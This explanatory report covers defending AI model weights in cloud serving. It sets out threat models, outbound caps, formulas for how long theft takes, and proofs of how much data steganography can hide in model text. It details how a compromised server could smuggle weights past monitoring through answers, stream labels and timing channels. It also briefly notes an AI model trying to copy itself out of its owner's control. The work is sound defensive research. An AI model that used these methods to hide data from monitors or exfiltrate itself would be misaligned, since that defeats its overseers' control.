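# Protecting AI Model Weights from Insiders and Malicious Clients in Cloud Serving

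## What has to be protected, and from whom

Model weight security means stopping outsiders and dishonest staff from copying a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of these numbers. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. To answer a question, software combines the weights with the words of the question in a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do the same without the owner's permission.

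A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access over the internet. Customers send questions to the company's machines, which send back answers. The same machines therefore have to hold the very expensive weights and constantly send data to strangers.

### Why weights attract thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, along with the data collection and the engineering. RAND lists what the thief would still need, which is cheap by comparison. This includes the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which a thief might infer from the weights.

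Weight theft is a safety risk as well as a financial one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push legitimate companies towards caution. The owner also cannot recall copies once they have spread.

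The value of stolen weights to a thief depends on how much better the model is than those anyone can download for free. Some developers publish their weights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best private models were less than a year ahead of these open-weight models. A stolen model's lead over them shrinks with time.

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft.

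Weights are easier to guard than know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas research ideas are spread across documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. Serving customers reduces this advantage by spreading the weights more widely. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), focuses on this phase because a provider spreads its service over rented chips and shared data centres, while the weights stay the same across millions of requests.

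### How a cloud service answers a request

A client may be a person using an app or another company's program. It sends its message, the prompt, to a gateway, a machine that passes requests to the inference server and returns the answers. The inference server holds the weights and does the computing.

The inference server processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word; RAND estimates that three English words make about four tokens. To produce each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

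Software generates the randomness by formula from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the draws. The same weights, prompt, settings and seed should therefore give the same answer every time, and in practice they nearly do. GPUs round their results, and the rounding varies with the order in which they add numbers, so occasionally two nearly equal candidates swap places and the model outputs a different token.

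Many services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Customers like this, but it means text leaves the provider's servers before the answer is complete. A provider that wants to check an answer must either hold the text back or check it after sending it.

Checking answers afterwards requires records. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the gateway log every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact model and code versions. Exfiltration means secretly moving data out of the system that ought to hold it. A trusted machine can later recompute an answer from this log and compare the tokens. This is called a replay check.

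More people can reach these machines than the diagram of client, gateway and server shows. Cohere hosts AI models for businesses, and its documentation, *Security Model*, lists the infrastructure provider among the parties in the path of a request. That provider supplies the computers, the network and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. It can read anything in the host's memory unless the service uses confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to outsiders which software is running. Cohere is concerned with customers' prompts, but the weights pass through the same machines.

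### Three adversaries

A client without inside help has only an account and sees only the model's answers. Such a client cannot download the weights from a working service through ordinary requests, but carefully chosen queries can still recover some of the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Tramèr and colleagues extracted the exact weights of a simple classifier through its public interface, and in which Carlini and colleagues obtained the exact final layer of a much larger model. A client can also train an imitation on the answers, which is called distillation, though Brown and colleagues note that the imitation typically performs significantly worse than the original.

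A colluding client is a customer account that a thief uses together with an inference server the thief has already taken over. The server has the weights, but the provider's network lets little out of it except replies to customers. So the thief opens accounts, sends ordinary prompts, and collects replies in which the server has hidden pieces of the weights. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which the sender alters the least significant bits of the pixels. The picture looks unchanged, but a recipient who knows the rule can read the message. In text, the choice between two equally natural words can encode part of a message in the same way.

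An attacker can hide information in the words of an answer or elsewhere. A covert channel is any path that carries information though nobody intended it to. For example, the timing of data packets can carry a message that a defender may miss even after inspecting every word.

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor, or an administrator at the data centre or the cloud company. Insiders may not need hidden messages to take the weights. Rinberg and colleagues mention a developer who uses valid credentials to copy a full set of weights to outside storage. They also note that a thief who obtains an encrypted backup then only has to steal the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest state attackers, also includes among insiders an AI model that tries to copy itself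 out of its owner's control. Its first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

These roles can combine, since a bribed administrator may take over the server for an outside thief. RAND grades defences by the strength of the attacker they can withstand, from amateurs to states, and attackers of different strengths may use any of the three routes.

Because a client alone cannot download the weights, most of the technical defences assume that the inference server is already compromised. Brown and colleagues do not consider how the attacker got in, and Rinberg and colleagues treat the server as fully corrupt. This assumption is a precaution in case other defences fail. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on the data leaving the most protected machines for the same reason, so that it holds "even if other security measures fail."

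The defences built on this assumption do little to address insiders. Brown and colleagues exclude a thief who can carry out a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude theft of the hardware. A provider could adopt everything they recommend and still lose its weights to a technician who removes the hardware.

### What favours each side

Rinberg and colleagues credit the defender with two advantages. The weights are very large, and the server's legitimate work is predictable.

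Frontier model weights take up terabytes, and one terabyte is as much data as roughly 330 million pages of English text, so a thief cannot slip them into a few messages like a password. A daily cap on how much data may leave the servers, called an outbound limit or egress limit, therefore slows the theft. But a thief can compress the weights before sending them and repair the damage from compression afterwards, which Brown and colleagues estimate could cut some thefts from months to days.

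The less obvious advantage, which is specific to this problem, is that the server's output is predictable. The provider has the weights, the prompt and the seed, so it can know almost exactly which answer its language model should have given. A security team watching an ordinary office network has no such reference for the emails staff send. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token in doubt at only about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has to confine any changes to those positions.

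The attacker, however, benefits from the volume of normal traffic. Customers expect to make an enormous number of requests, and a large provider may have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of its data centres every day. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, observe that a provider can monitor and limit this channel but cannot close it. An outbound limit below what customers need breaks the product, and that need increases as the business grows.

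### Three speeds of theft

The contest between size and volume comes down to time, and Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by how long they take.

Only automatic limits can help against a theft that finishes before staff can respond. For example, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could have each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which a modern connection can transfer in seconds.

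A theft at intermediate speed takes days or weeks, so the provider's security team has time to isolate machines and close accounts if something alerts them. Detection is most useful against thefts at this speed.

If stealing a model's weights takes months or years, the model may be outdated by the time the thief has all of them. Private models have only a short lead over open-weight ones, so weights that take two years to steal will probably be worse than what anyone can download by then. This argument would weaken if the lead grew.

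Any working detector forces a thief either to move quickly and get caught or to move slowly and stay below the alarm threshold. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about one terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that replay checks would increase the time needed for an undetected theft from about one day to more than 200.

A low leak rate protects only large secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a hidden message that carried about 0.03 bits per token on one model, and their detector did not notice it within 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take some 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or a little over 6,000 words. A thief who can already reach an encrypted copy of the weights would need to leak only the key to it.

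### What counts as evidence

Providers are unlikely to let outsiders try to steal their flagship models and publish the results, so the case for each defence rests on several kinds of indirect evidence.

Estimates of whether a theft would succeed depend on assumed inputs. Brown and colleagues divide the compressed size of the weights by the amount that colluding accounts can hide per day to get the length of the theft in days, then apply a fixed daily chance of discovery. If that chance were 1%, which is a guess, a ten-day theft would succeed about 90% of the time and a 200-day theft about 13%. These calculations are useful for finding which inputs matter most.

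A mathematical proof can cover every possible attacker, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as its conditions hold. Rinberg and colleagues prove limits on how much information an answer can hide, provided that the logs are accurate, the replay machine is sound, and no covert channel exists outside the text. They concede that it is unclear how closely real systems fit the mathematical description behind their tighter limits.

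Experiments run on real hardware with real rounding errors, but they usually test attacks that the researchers built themselves. The models also tend to be small. Rinberg and colleagues tested open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues went up to 32 billion. A detector that catches these attacks on models of this size may do worse against a cleverer attack or a larger system.

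A successful attack on a live commercial service proves that the weakness existed that day, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the service was secure, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Incidents and court cases show what people with access have done for money or out of loyalty to someone else, but only when somebody noticed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed thefts, which could mean that none happened or that nobody detected one.

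Expert ratings can cover questions that no one can test, such as whether a company could withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. Their views are informed, but they are still judgments, and some experts have a stake in the answer. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several co-authors work for Irregular, a security company, and the paper discloses that the company could profit if others adopt these recommendations.

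## Estimates of how long an outbound limit delays theft

If inference servers can send out only a limited number of bytes a day, even a thief who controls all of them needs a minimum number of days to get the weights out. Estimating that minimum requires the size of the weights, the amount of traffic customers need, and a guess at how much of that traffic the thief could use.

### Greenblatt's proposal

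Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for such limits in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are so large that a company might be able to cap its servers' total outbound data below the size of the weights for as long as it sells access to the model. Under such a cap, attackers who took over every inference server would still have to break into the building to steal the weights.

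An outbound limit only works if customers' answers do not dwarf the weights. Greenblatt argued that they would not, because a company whose best model handled vastly more tokens for customers than it saw in training would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger model. He therefore expected customer traffic to exceed the training data by a factor of 10 to 100 at most. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers who want the most capable model for their money train on about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Most of the tokens a model handles are also prompts, which need not be sent out again. Greenblatt concluded that the numbers of generated tokens and parameters might be roughly similar. He added that the argument was weaker for cheaper models, which companies train on far more tokens per parameter so that they cost less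 to run.

He used GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, as his example. He estimated GPT-4's weights at one terabyte after compression and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which put GPT-6 at 100 terabytes. If GPT-6 wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. If the provider could compress each token to 0.1 bits before sending it, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. He called the 0.1 figure optimistic, and the result depends heavily on it. At one bit per token the books would take up as much space as the weights, and as plain text they would take up about 36 times as much.

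Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a company could use upload limits fairly cheaply to make physical theft the only way to take the weights. He estimated about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful layer of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject, and had published the post without specialist review.

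### Traffic and model sizes in 2026

Traffic has grown greatly since then. Google (2025) reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from 980 trillion that July. By May 2026 the figure was 3.2 quadrillion, according to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026). TechRadar also reports that Google's application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' programs use its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the rate a year earlier. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute for its own APIs earlier in the year. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its volume at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI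 Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026).

The traffic of a single model matters more for weight theft, because a thief who takes over the servers running one model can hide data only in that model's answers. In a rare per-model figure, NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed more than 100 trillion tokens through the company's APIs in the two weeks after its November 2026 launch, or about 7 trillion a day.

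All these figures greatly overstate how much text leaves the building, because "processed" tokens include prompts. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Repeated prompts of this kind made up more than 85% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. None of the companies says what share of its tokens are answers, so the table below gives results for a tenth and a hundredth. It assumes 4.5 bytes of plain text per token, based on six characters per word, including the space, and four tokens for every three words.

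| Service | Tokens processed per day | Text sent per day if 10% are answers | If 1% are answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products, May 2026 (TechRadar) | 105 trillion | 47 TB | 4.7 TB |
| Google's model APIs, third quarter of 2026 (TechRadar) | 46 trillion | 21 TB | 2.1 TB |
| OpenAI's APIs, 2026 | 22 trillion | 10 TB | 1 TB |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | 20 trillion | 9 TB | 0.9 TB |
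| Gemini 4 Neon through APIs, first two weeks (NDTV Profit) | 7 trillion | 3 TB | 0.3 TB |

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. Brown and colleagues assumed that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each. Providers often store each parameter in one byte or half a byte to save memory, and at half a byte the model takes up 0.9 terabytes, close to Greenblatt's figure. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes at half a byte to one byte each. Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte". Most public figures fall between one and six terabytes.

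In an addendum to his forecast, Greenblatt started from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Assuming that GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them and that output grew tenfold with each generation, he estimated that GPT-6 would generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months. If a tenth of Gemini 4 Neon's tokens are answers and its early pace holds, it will generate about 130 trillion answer tokens in six months, which is close to his estimate. But he expected the weights to take up 100 terabytes, and the known models of 2026 are a small fraction of that size. If Neon's weights take up three terabytes, which is a guess, six months of its answers as plain text would take up as much space as nearly 200 copies of the weights, or about one copy a day.

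Greenblatt has since said that he finds the idea somewhat less compelling, because developers have turned to smaller models that do more computing per answer. The growth in traffic mostly weakens his 25% estimate, which was for a cap making network theft impossible. His 60% estimate required only that a cap make theft slow enough to catch, which may still be achievable.

### Calculating the length of a theft

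Brown and colleagues turned the problem into two short formulas. Their thief controls the inference server and collects the weights through colluding clients.

days = (model size × compressed fraction) ÷ (output per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

The compressed fraction is the compressed size of the weights divided by their original size, so it is 1/16 for weights compressed sixteenfold. The hidden share is the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. The second formula multiplies the thief's chances of going unnoticed on each day. It assumes that a theft fails if anyone notices it before it is complete.

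Suppose a theft would take 100 days and the provider has a 1% chance of noticing it on any one day. The thief goes unnoticed for all 100 days with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the thief can first compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the theft takes just over six days and, with the same daily chance of detection, succeeds about 94% of the time.

The formula multiplies or divides by each input, so a tenfold error in any input produces a tenfold error in the estimate. Brown and colleagues based their inputs on a service like GPT-4's. They assumed 100 million daily users and judged that a thief could run no more than 0.2% of the accounts, or 200,000, without attracting suspicion. They set the hidden share at a tenth, based on earlier research that hid up to 5 bits in a word that takes about 40 bits to send. They also assumed extreme compression, to 1/32 of the original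 size, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With these inputs, the formula gives the following times for stealing a 3.6-terabyte model, depending on how much data each account receives per day.

| Daily output per account | Bits per account | Time to steal the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
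| Text, one image, 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For a text service, stealing the uncompressed weights would take more than 16 years and would almost certainly fail. Stealing compressed weights would take about six months and succeed 83% of the time at the assumed detection rate, or 15% of the time at a rate of 1% a day. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, and whether a six-month delay is safe depends largely on it.

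Brown and colleagues concede that their detection rate stays the same however fast the thief leaks data. A thief using 200,000 accounts at once runs no greater daily risk than one using 200, so under the formula a thief should always go as fast as possible. In practice, larger thefts leave more traces. If the daily chance of detection instead rises in proportion to the data leaked, a thief who doubles his speed faces a 2% chance for 50 days rather than 1% for 100, and his chance of escaping detection stays at about 36 or 37%. Compressing the weights sixteenfold still raises that chance to about 94%, because he has less data to leak.

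### A cap as large as the weights

A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day needs a cap of at least a terabyte a day. If the model is also one terabyte, as Rinberg and colleagues assumed in their estimates, a thief who could use the whole allowance for stolen data would finish in a day. A cap alone therefore delays theft very little once daily traffic is as large as the weights, and by the figures above, the busiest models have reached or passed that point.

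For the one-day theft, though, the thief must own the accounts that receive the terabyte, because the gateway sends each answer to the customer who asked for it. At Brown and colleagues' figure of ten pages a day per account, he would need about 33 million accounts. He would need far fewer if each used the service heavily, but unusually heavy use is easier to spot. A thief who also controls the gateway needs no accounts, and only a cap enforced beyond the gateway can slow him.

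To use all the traffic allowed under the cap, a thief would have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data. Every request would fail for 24 hours, and someone would surely notice. To avoid notice, he can use only the small part of real answers that he can alter without spoiling them, plus any unused capacity under the cap. If he can hide 0.1 terabytes of stolen data in each day's traffic, stealing one terabyte takes ten days, even if he collects every answer.

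This defence depends on how quickly staff respond. A thief who had already compressed a one-terabyte model sixteenfold could send it out in an hour and a half using the service's full outbound traffic, and customers might mistake the resulting garbled answers for an ordinary outage. Operators would need to have decided in advance to cut the outbound connection when many answers are garbled.

A company can also divide its traffic among many sites and cap each one separately. If ten data centres share the terabyte equally, each needs an allowance of only 100 gigabytes a day, and a thief who breaks into one needs ten days to copy the weights. OpenAI's API traffic, at the higher estimate in the table, would come to about a terabyte a day per site if it were spread over ten. But a thief who breaks into all ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in one day. This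 may well be possible if the sites run the same software under the same administrators. Separate caps help most against a thief who depends on local access, such as a bribed technician.

### The wrapping around streamed tokens

The calculations so far include only the text of the answers. Streaming adds more data, because every message also carries labels that typically identify the answer, the type of message, and which part is the text. These labels can easily take up more space than the token itself.

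Suppose a message carries one token and 100 bytes of labels. The text of an average token takes 4.5 bytes, so the labels are about 22 times as large. The token's information would fit in even less space, since 18 bits (just over 2 bytes) are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 200,000. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in this format would send about 23 terabytes in total. A cap measured at the cable would have to allow all of it, and a thief who could fill the labels with stolen data could remove a one-terabyte model in about an hour.

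Whether a thief can hide weights in the labels depends on which machine writes them. If the inference server writes them and the gateway passes them on, the thief can hide data in any label that may vary. For example, an identifier of 16 random bytes could carry 128 bits per message, while the method that Brown and colleagues relied on hides about 4 bits in a token of text. Encrypted data looks random too, so inspecting the identifier alone cannot reveal whether it contains a piece of the weights. Timestamps, token counts and optional spaces can hold smaller amounts of data.

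To fix this, the gateway, which does not hold the weights, can build the message itself. The inference server then sends only token numbers in a fixed layout, and the gateway converts them to text and adds its own identifiers, times and counts. The provider can set the cap on the link between the two machines, where a terabyte of text takes up about half a terabyte as token numbers. The thief can no longer hide data in the identifiers, times and counts, but can still encode it in the choice of tokens and may be able to signal through the timing of messages.

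Grouping reduces the overhead further. Greenblatt suggested bundling 128 customers' answers into one message and sending ten tokens of each at a time, so that one label of 8 or 16 bits could identify the whole bundle. The text would arrive a little less smoothly. At his hoped-for 0.1 bits per token, the contents would take only about 100 bits, while the headers of standard internet protocols take at least 40 bytes, or 320 bits, per packet. He therefore assumed that the company would write its own protocol for this link. Alternatively, he thought, a provider could tolerate large overhead if it made sure that attackers could not use it to carry data, though he expected this to be harder than counting every bit sent.

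### What can stay inside

The cap can be tighter if the inference server has less data to send out. Prompts are the easiest data to omit, because the gateway already has them from the customer. The server can refer to each request by a short number instead of sending the prompt back.

Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and customers often do not need to see it. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, keeping the reasoning inside the data centre cuts the outgoing text by more than 90%. Some services have the model write several answers and pick the best. Greenblatt credits Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, with suggesting that they make this choice inside the data centre and send out only that answer. He recommended storing the unsent text and having another AI check it, since a company that hides its models' reasoning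 from customers still needs to know what it contains.

Agents complicate this. An agent's notes to itself can stay inside the data centre, but its commands to computers elsewhere have to go out, and a later step may refer to notes written hours earlier. The provider then has to store those notes inside and track which conversation they belong to.

A company's own researchers are also heavy users, and may want to copy millions of model outputs to their computers for analysis. Greenblatt proposed moving the researchers' machines next to the inference servers and capping the data that leaves the combined area. An inner data centre would hold the weights, a middle one would hold the researchers' machines, and an outer one would serve customers. Each boundary would have a limit on the data crossing it. Much research can be done entirely within the middle data centre.

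### Spikes, pictures and sound

A bandwidth limit set at average traffic would cut customers off at the busiest hour, so the limit has to allow for the peak. If the peak is three times the average, a service that normally sends one terabyte a day needs a limit that would allow three terabytes a day if the line were kept full around the clock. A thief with accounts to receive the data could then take the spare two terabytes each day without displacing any customer's answers.

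A provider can narrow this gap by combining a speed limit with a smaller daily budget. The line might allow three times the average rate for an hour, while a meter stops all outbound traffic at 1.2 terabytes a day. This leaves the thief 0.2 terabytes of spare room a day, but a sudden rush of new customers could shut the service down. Staff would then have to decide quickly whether to raise the budget, and a thief might hope they raise it out of habit.

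Allowing for images, speech and video raises a cap much more than allowing for spikes does. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day raises an account's traffic about 50-fold, and half an hour of video raises it about 37,500-fold. A cap high enough for video gives almost no protection to a model of a few terabytes. Data may also be easier to hide in media files than in text, because small changes to a pixel or a sound wave are harder to notice than an odd word. Brown and colleagues assume that hidden data makes up a tenth of the traffic for all media, so they may overestimate how long theft would take.

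One proposal is to run the language model on servers with a small outbound allowance and pass its text to other servers, which turn it into speech or pictures and send the large files to customers. These other servers never hold the language model's weights, so their heavy traffic does not help anyone steal them. The image and speech models remain exposed, but they may matter less to the company. The arrangement suits products that use separate models to generate images and speech. A single model that produces everything would need to send its output to the other servers in some compact form.

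### Enforcing the cap

A limit set in the inference server's own software fails if the thief controls that server, so the limit has to be outside it. The gateway can count bytes, but it runs complicated software, and the same attack may compromise it. The most dependable limit is the speed of the line. A terabyte a day is about 93 megabits a second, so a provider could enforce roughly that limit by connecting the protected room to the outside through a link that physically cannot exceed 100 megabits a second. Over a 100-gigabit link, common in large data centres, the same terabyte would leave in 80 seconds.

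Greenblatt also wanted several independent meters, so that a thief would have to defeat all of them to hide excess traffic. Optical splitters, passive devices that divide the light in a fibre, would send a copy of the outgoing signal to each meter. He suggested building some of the meters from hardware made by a different manufacturing process, in case a supplier had hidden a back door in the usual chips. The meters could be very simple, with no internet connection and only a display for staff to read.

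Incoming data needs much more capacity than outgoing data because prompts are much larger than answers and software updates also have to come in. Greenblatt proposed sending as much incoming data as possible over cables that can physically carry data in only one direction, though he did not know how hard this would be. He expected administrators to need only a tiny amount of outgoing capacity to manage the machines remotely. He also said the company might have to secure the computers that operate the cables, as well as the meters, because the timing of messages could carry signals.

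Physical security has to be as strict as the limit on the cable. In Greenblatt's strongest version, the data centre has thick concrete walls, a metal lining that blocks radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data. Nothing physical leaves except staff, whom guards search and scan, though storage devices without metal might still get past the scanners. Staff work in groups of five so that they can watch one another. The company would apply these rules once training had begun, or train the model at a separate site and carry the weights over by hand. Greenblatt thought a preliminary version with fewer precautions would still be valuable. It would have to include the outbound limit, because walls and searches do not stop data from leaving by cable.

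Even a perfect cap would not stop a thief from staying inside the compromised servers and using the model there without the provider's monitoring. This needs little bandwidth because he sends in questions and takes out only the answers. Greenblatt thought this would probably be much less harmful than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a provider could make it hard for an intruder to keep doing this without eventually being detected.

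## Proofs of how much data ordinary text can hide

An outbound limit caps how many bytes leave the servers, but how fast a thief can steal the weights also depends on what fraction of those bytes can carry stolen data unnoticed. Brown and colleagues assumed a tenth, but a better method might hide more. Long before language models could write, cryptographers began proving limits on how much data any method can hide.

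### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) traces the subject to a puzzle Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message they exchange and will put both in solitary confinement if he sees anything that looks like a code. Encryption alone does not help, because scrambled letters would give them away, so their messages must look innocent. In cloud serving, Alice is the compromised inference server, Bob is the colluding client, and the warden is the provider's monitoring.

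Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) defines precisely what it means for a message with hidden data to look innocent. In the model, a warden uses a statistical test to decide whether a message came from an innocent writer or one hiding data. Cachin measures the difference between the two writers by relative entropy, which is zero when both produce every possible text with the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. At zero, even a warden with unlimited computing power can only guess.

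Hopper and colleagues require only that a warden with realistic computing power cannot reliably detect hidden messages. In their test, the warden knows the hiding method and how often innocent writers produce each text, and he chooses the messages for Alice to hide. He then receives either texts containing those messages or ordinary texts, and has to tell which. The method is secure if no practical warden does noticeably better than random guessing.

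Secure methods of hiding data in ordinary text provably exist if two conditions hold, and both are necessary. The sender must be able to produce samples of innocent text, and one-way functions must exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist because ordinary encryption depends on them. In one such method, the sender drafts innocent messages until a secret formula shared with the recipient turns one of them into the bits to be sent. Hiding 20 bits in a single message this way takes about a million drafts. An inference server needs no drafts because it computes the probability of every possible next token.

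This result is a problem for a provider that hopes to catch thieves by scanning answers for odd wording. Rinberg and colleagues restate it for practical filters. For any such filter, some hiding method produces texts that the filter flags hardly more often than honest ones. That method may be too slow to use, but because it exists, no filter that looks only at the text can guarantee detection.

### The entropy ceiling

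Alice can hide only as much as the randomness of innocent text allows. Entropy measures that randomness in bits. If the possible texts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose a model has to continue "The weather today is", and gives "nice" a 90% chance and "fine" a 10% chance. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits. A crude code could send a full bit by using "nice" for 0 and "fine" for 1. But about half the bits of an encrypted message are ones, so "fine" would turn up half the time. Over 20 such choices, the warden would see "fine" about ten times instead of two.

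By Cachin's measure, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−D), where D is the relative entropy. The crude code has a D of 0.53 per choice, so after one choice the warden misses at least 69% of the time. After 20 choices D is 10.6, and this lower bound falls below 0.1%.

A better code copies how the software normally samples a word. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "nice" if it is below 0.9 and "fine" otherwise. Alice reads her encrypted message as a number between 0 and 1 and uses it in place of the random draw. Encrypted data looks random, so "fine" still appears a tenth of the time and the warden sees nothing unusual. Bob knows the probabilities, so he learns 3.3 bits from "fine", because the number must be at least 0.9, and 0.15 bits from "nice", because it must be below 0.9. The average is 0.47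 bits, which equals the entropy of the choice.

No undetectable method can exceed that average. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can represent data in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. If Bob can recover the message from the text, the text is a code for the message, so hiding more bits on average than the text's entropy would contradict Shannon's theorem.

Hopper and colleagues get a lower limit, the min-entropy, because their method must hide the same number of bits in every text, even the most predictable one. Over ten choices like the one above, the most likely text uses "nice" every time and has a probability of 35%. A method that hides a fixed number of bits can therefore hide at most about 1.5 bits in the ten choices, while a method that hides more in surprising texts can average 4.7 bits.

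Researchers have gradually closed the gap between the entropy ceiling and what working methods achieve. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method for simple sources, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The amount of data it hides approaches the entropy as texts get longer. Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, hides data securely in text from language models, but according to *Shifting-Merging* (2025) it leaves some of the entropy unused.

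In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a hiding method is perfectly undetectable if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling pairs two random quantities, here the encrypted message and the text, without changing the probabilities of either. They also proved that, among such methods, the one that sends the most information uses the coupling with the least entropy. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates both theorems.

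Finding that coupling exactly is computationally hard. The best known algorithm comes within one bit of it, according to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), and this shortfall recurs throughout the text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the 2023 method also sometimes garbles bits and runs slowly with language models' large vocabularies. These problems are being overcome. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that Yan and Murawaki's method uses about 100% of the entropy in tests.

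A defender should therefore assume that a thief can hide as much data in a model's text as the text's entropy allows. Pang and Bai (2026) note in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that large language models tend to write predictable text, which severely limits how much anyone can hide in it. If a model's answers averaged one bit of entropy per token, a thief could hide 28 gigabytes a day in the output of a service that sent out a terabyte of text daily. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take 36 days, even if the thief collected every answer.

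To read the hidden data at the full rate, the client needs the model's probabilities, which he normally can't compute without the model he is trying to steal. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that he might first steal a smaller model served by the same company, then use that model's answers to exfiltrate the larger one. He could also train an imitation that is accurate on a narrow set of prompts. Some services return the probabilities of the leading candidates along with each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built their test attacks on this feature and found no such field in Anthropic's interface. They warn that withholding the probabilities would only force a thief to use a slower code.

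### What the seed changes

A provider that records the seed can work out what the model would have written without a hidden message, because the seed fixes the random draw. Simmons's warden has no way to do this for Alice. If the draw in the weather example was 0.37, the model would have output "nice" without tampering, so "fine" is evidence of tampering.

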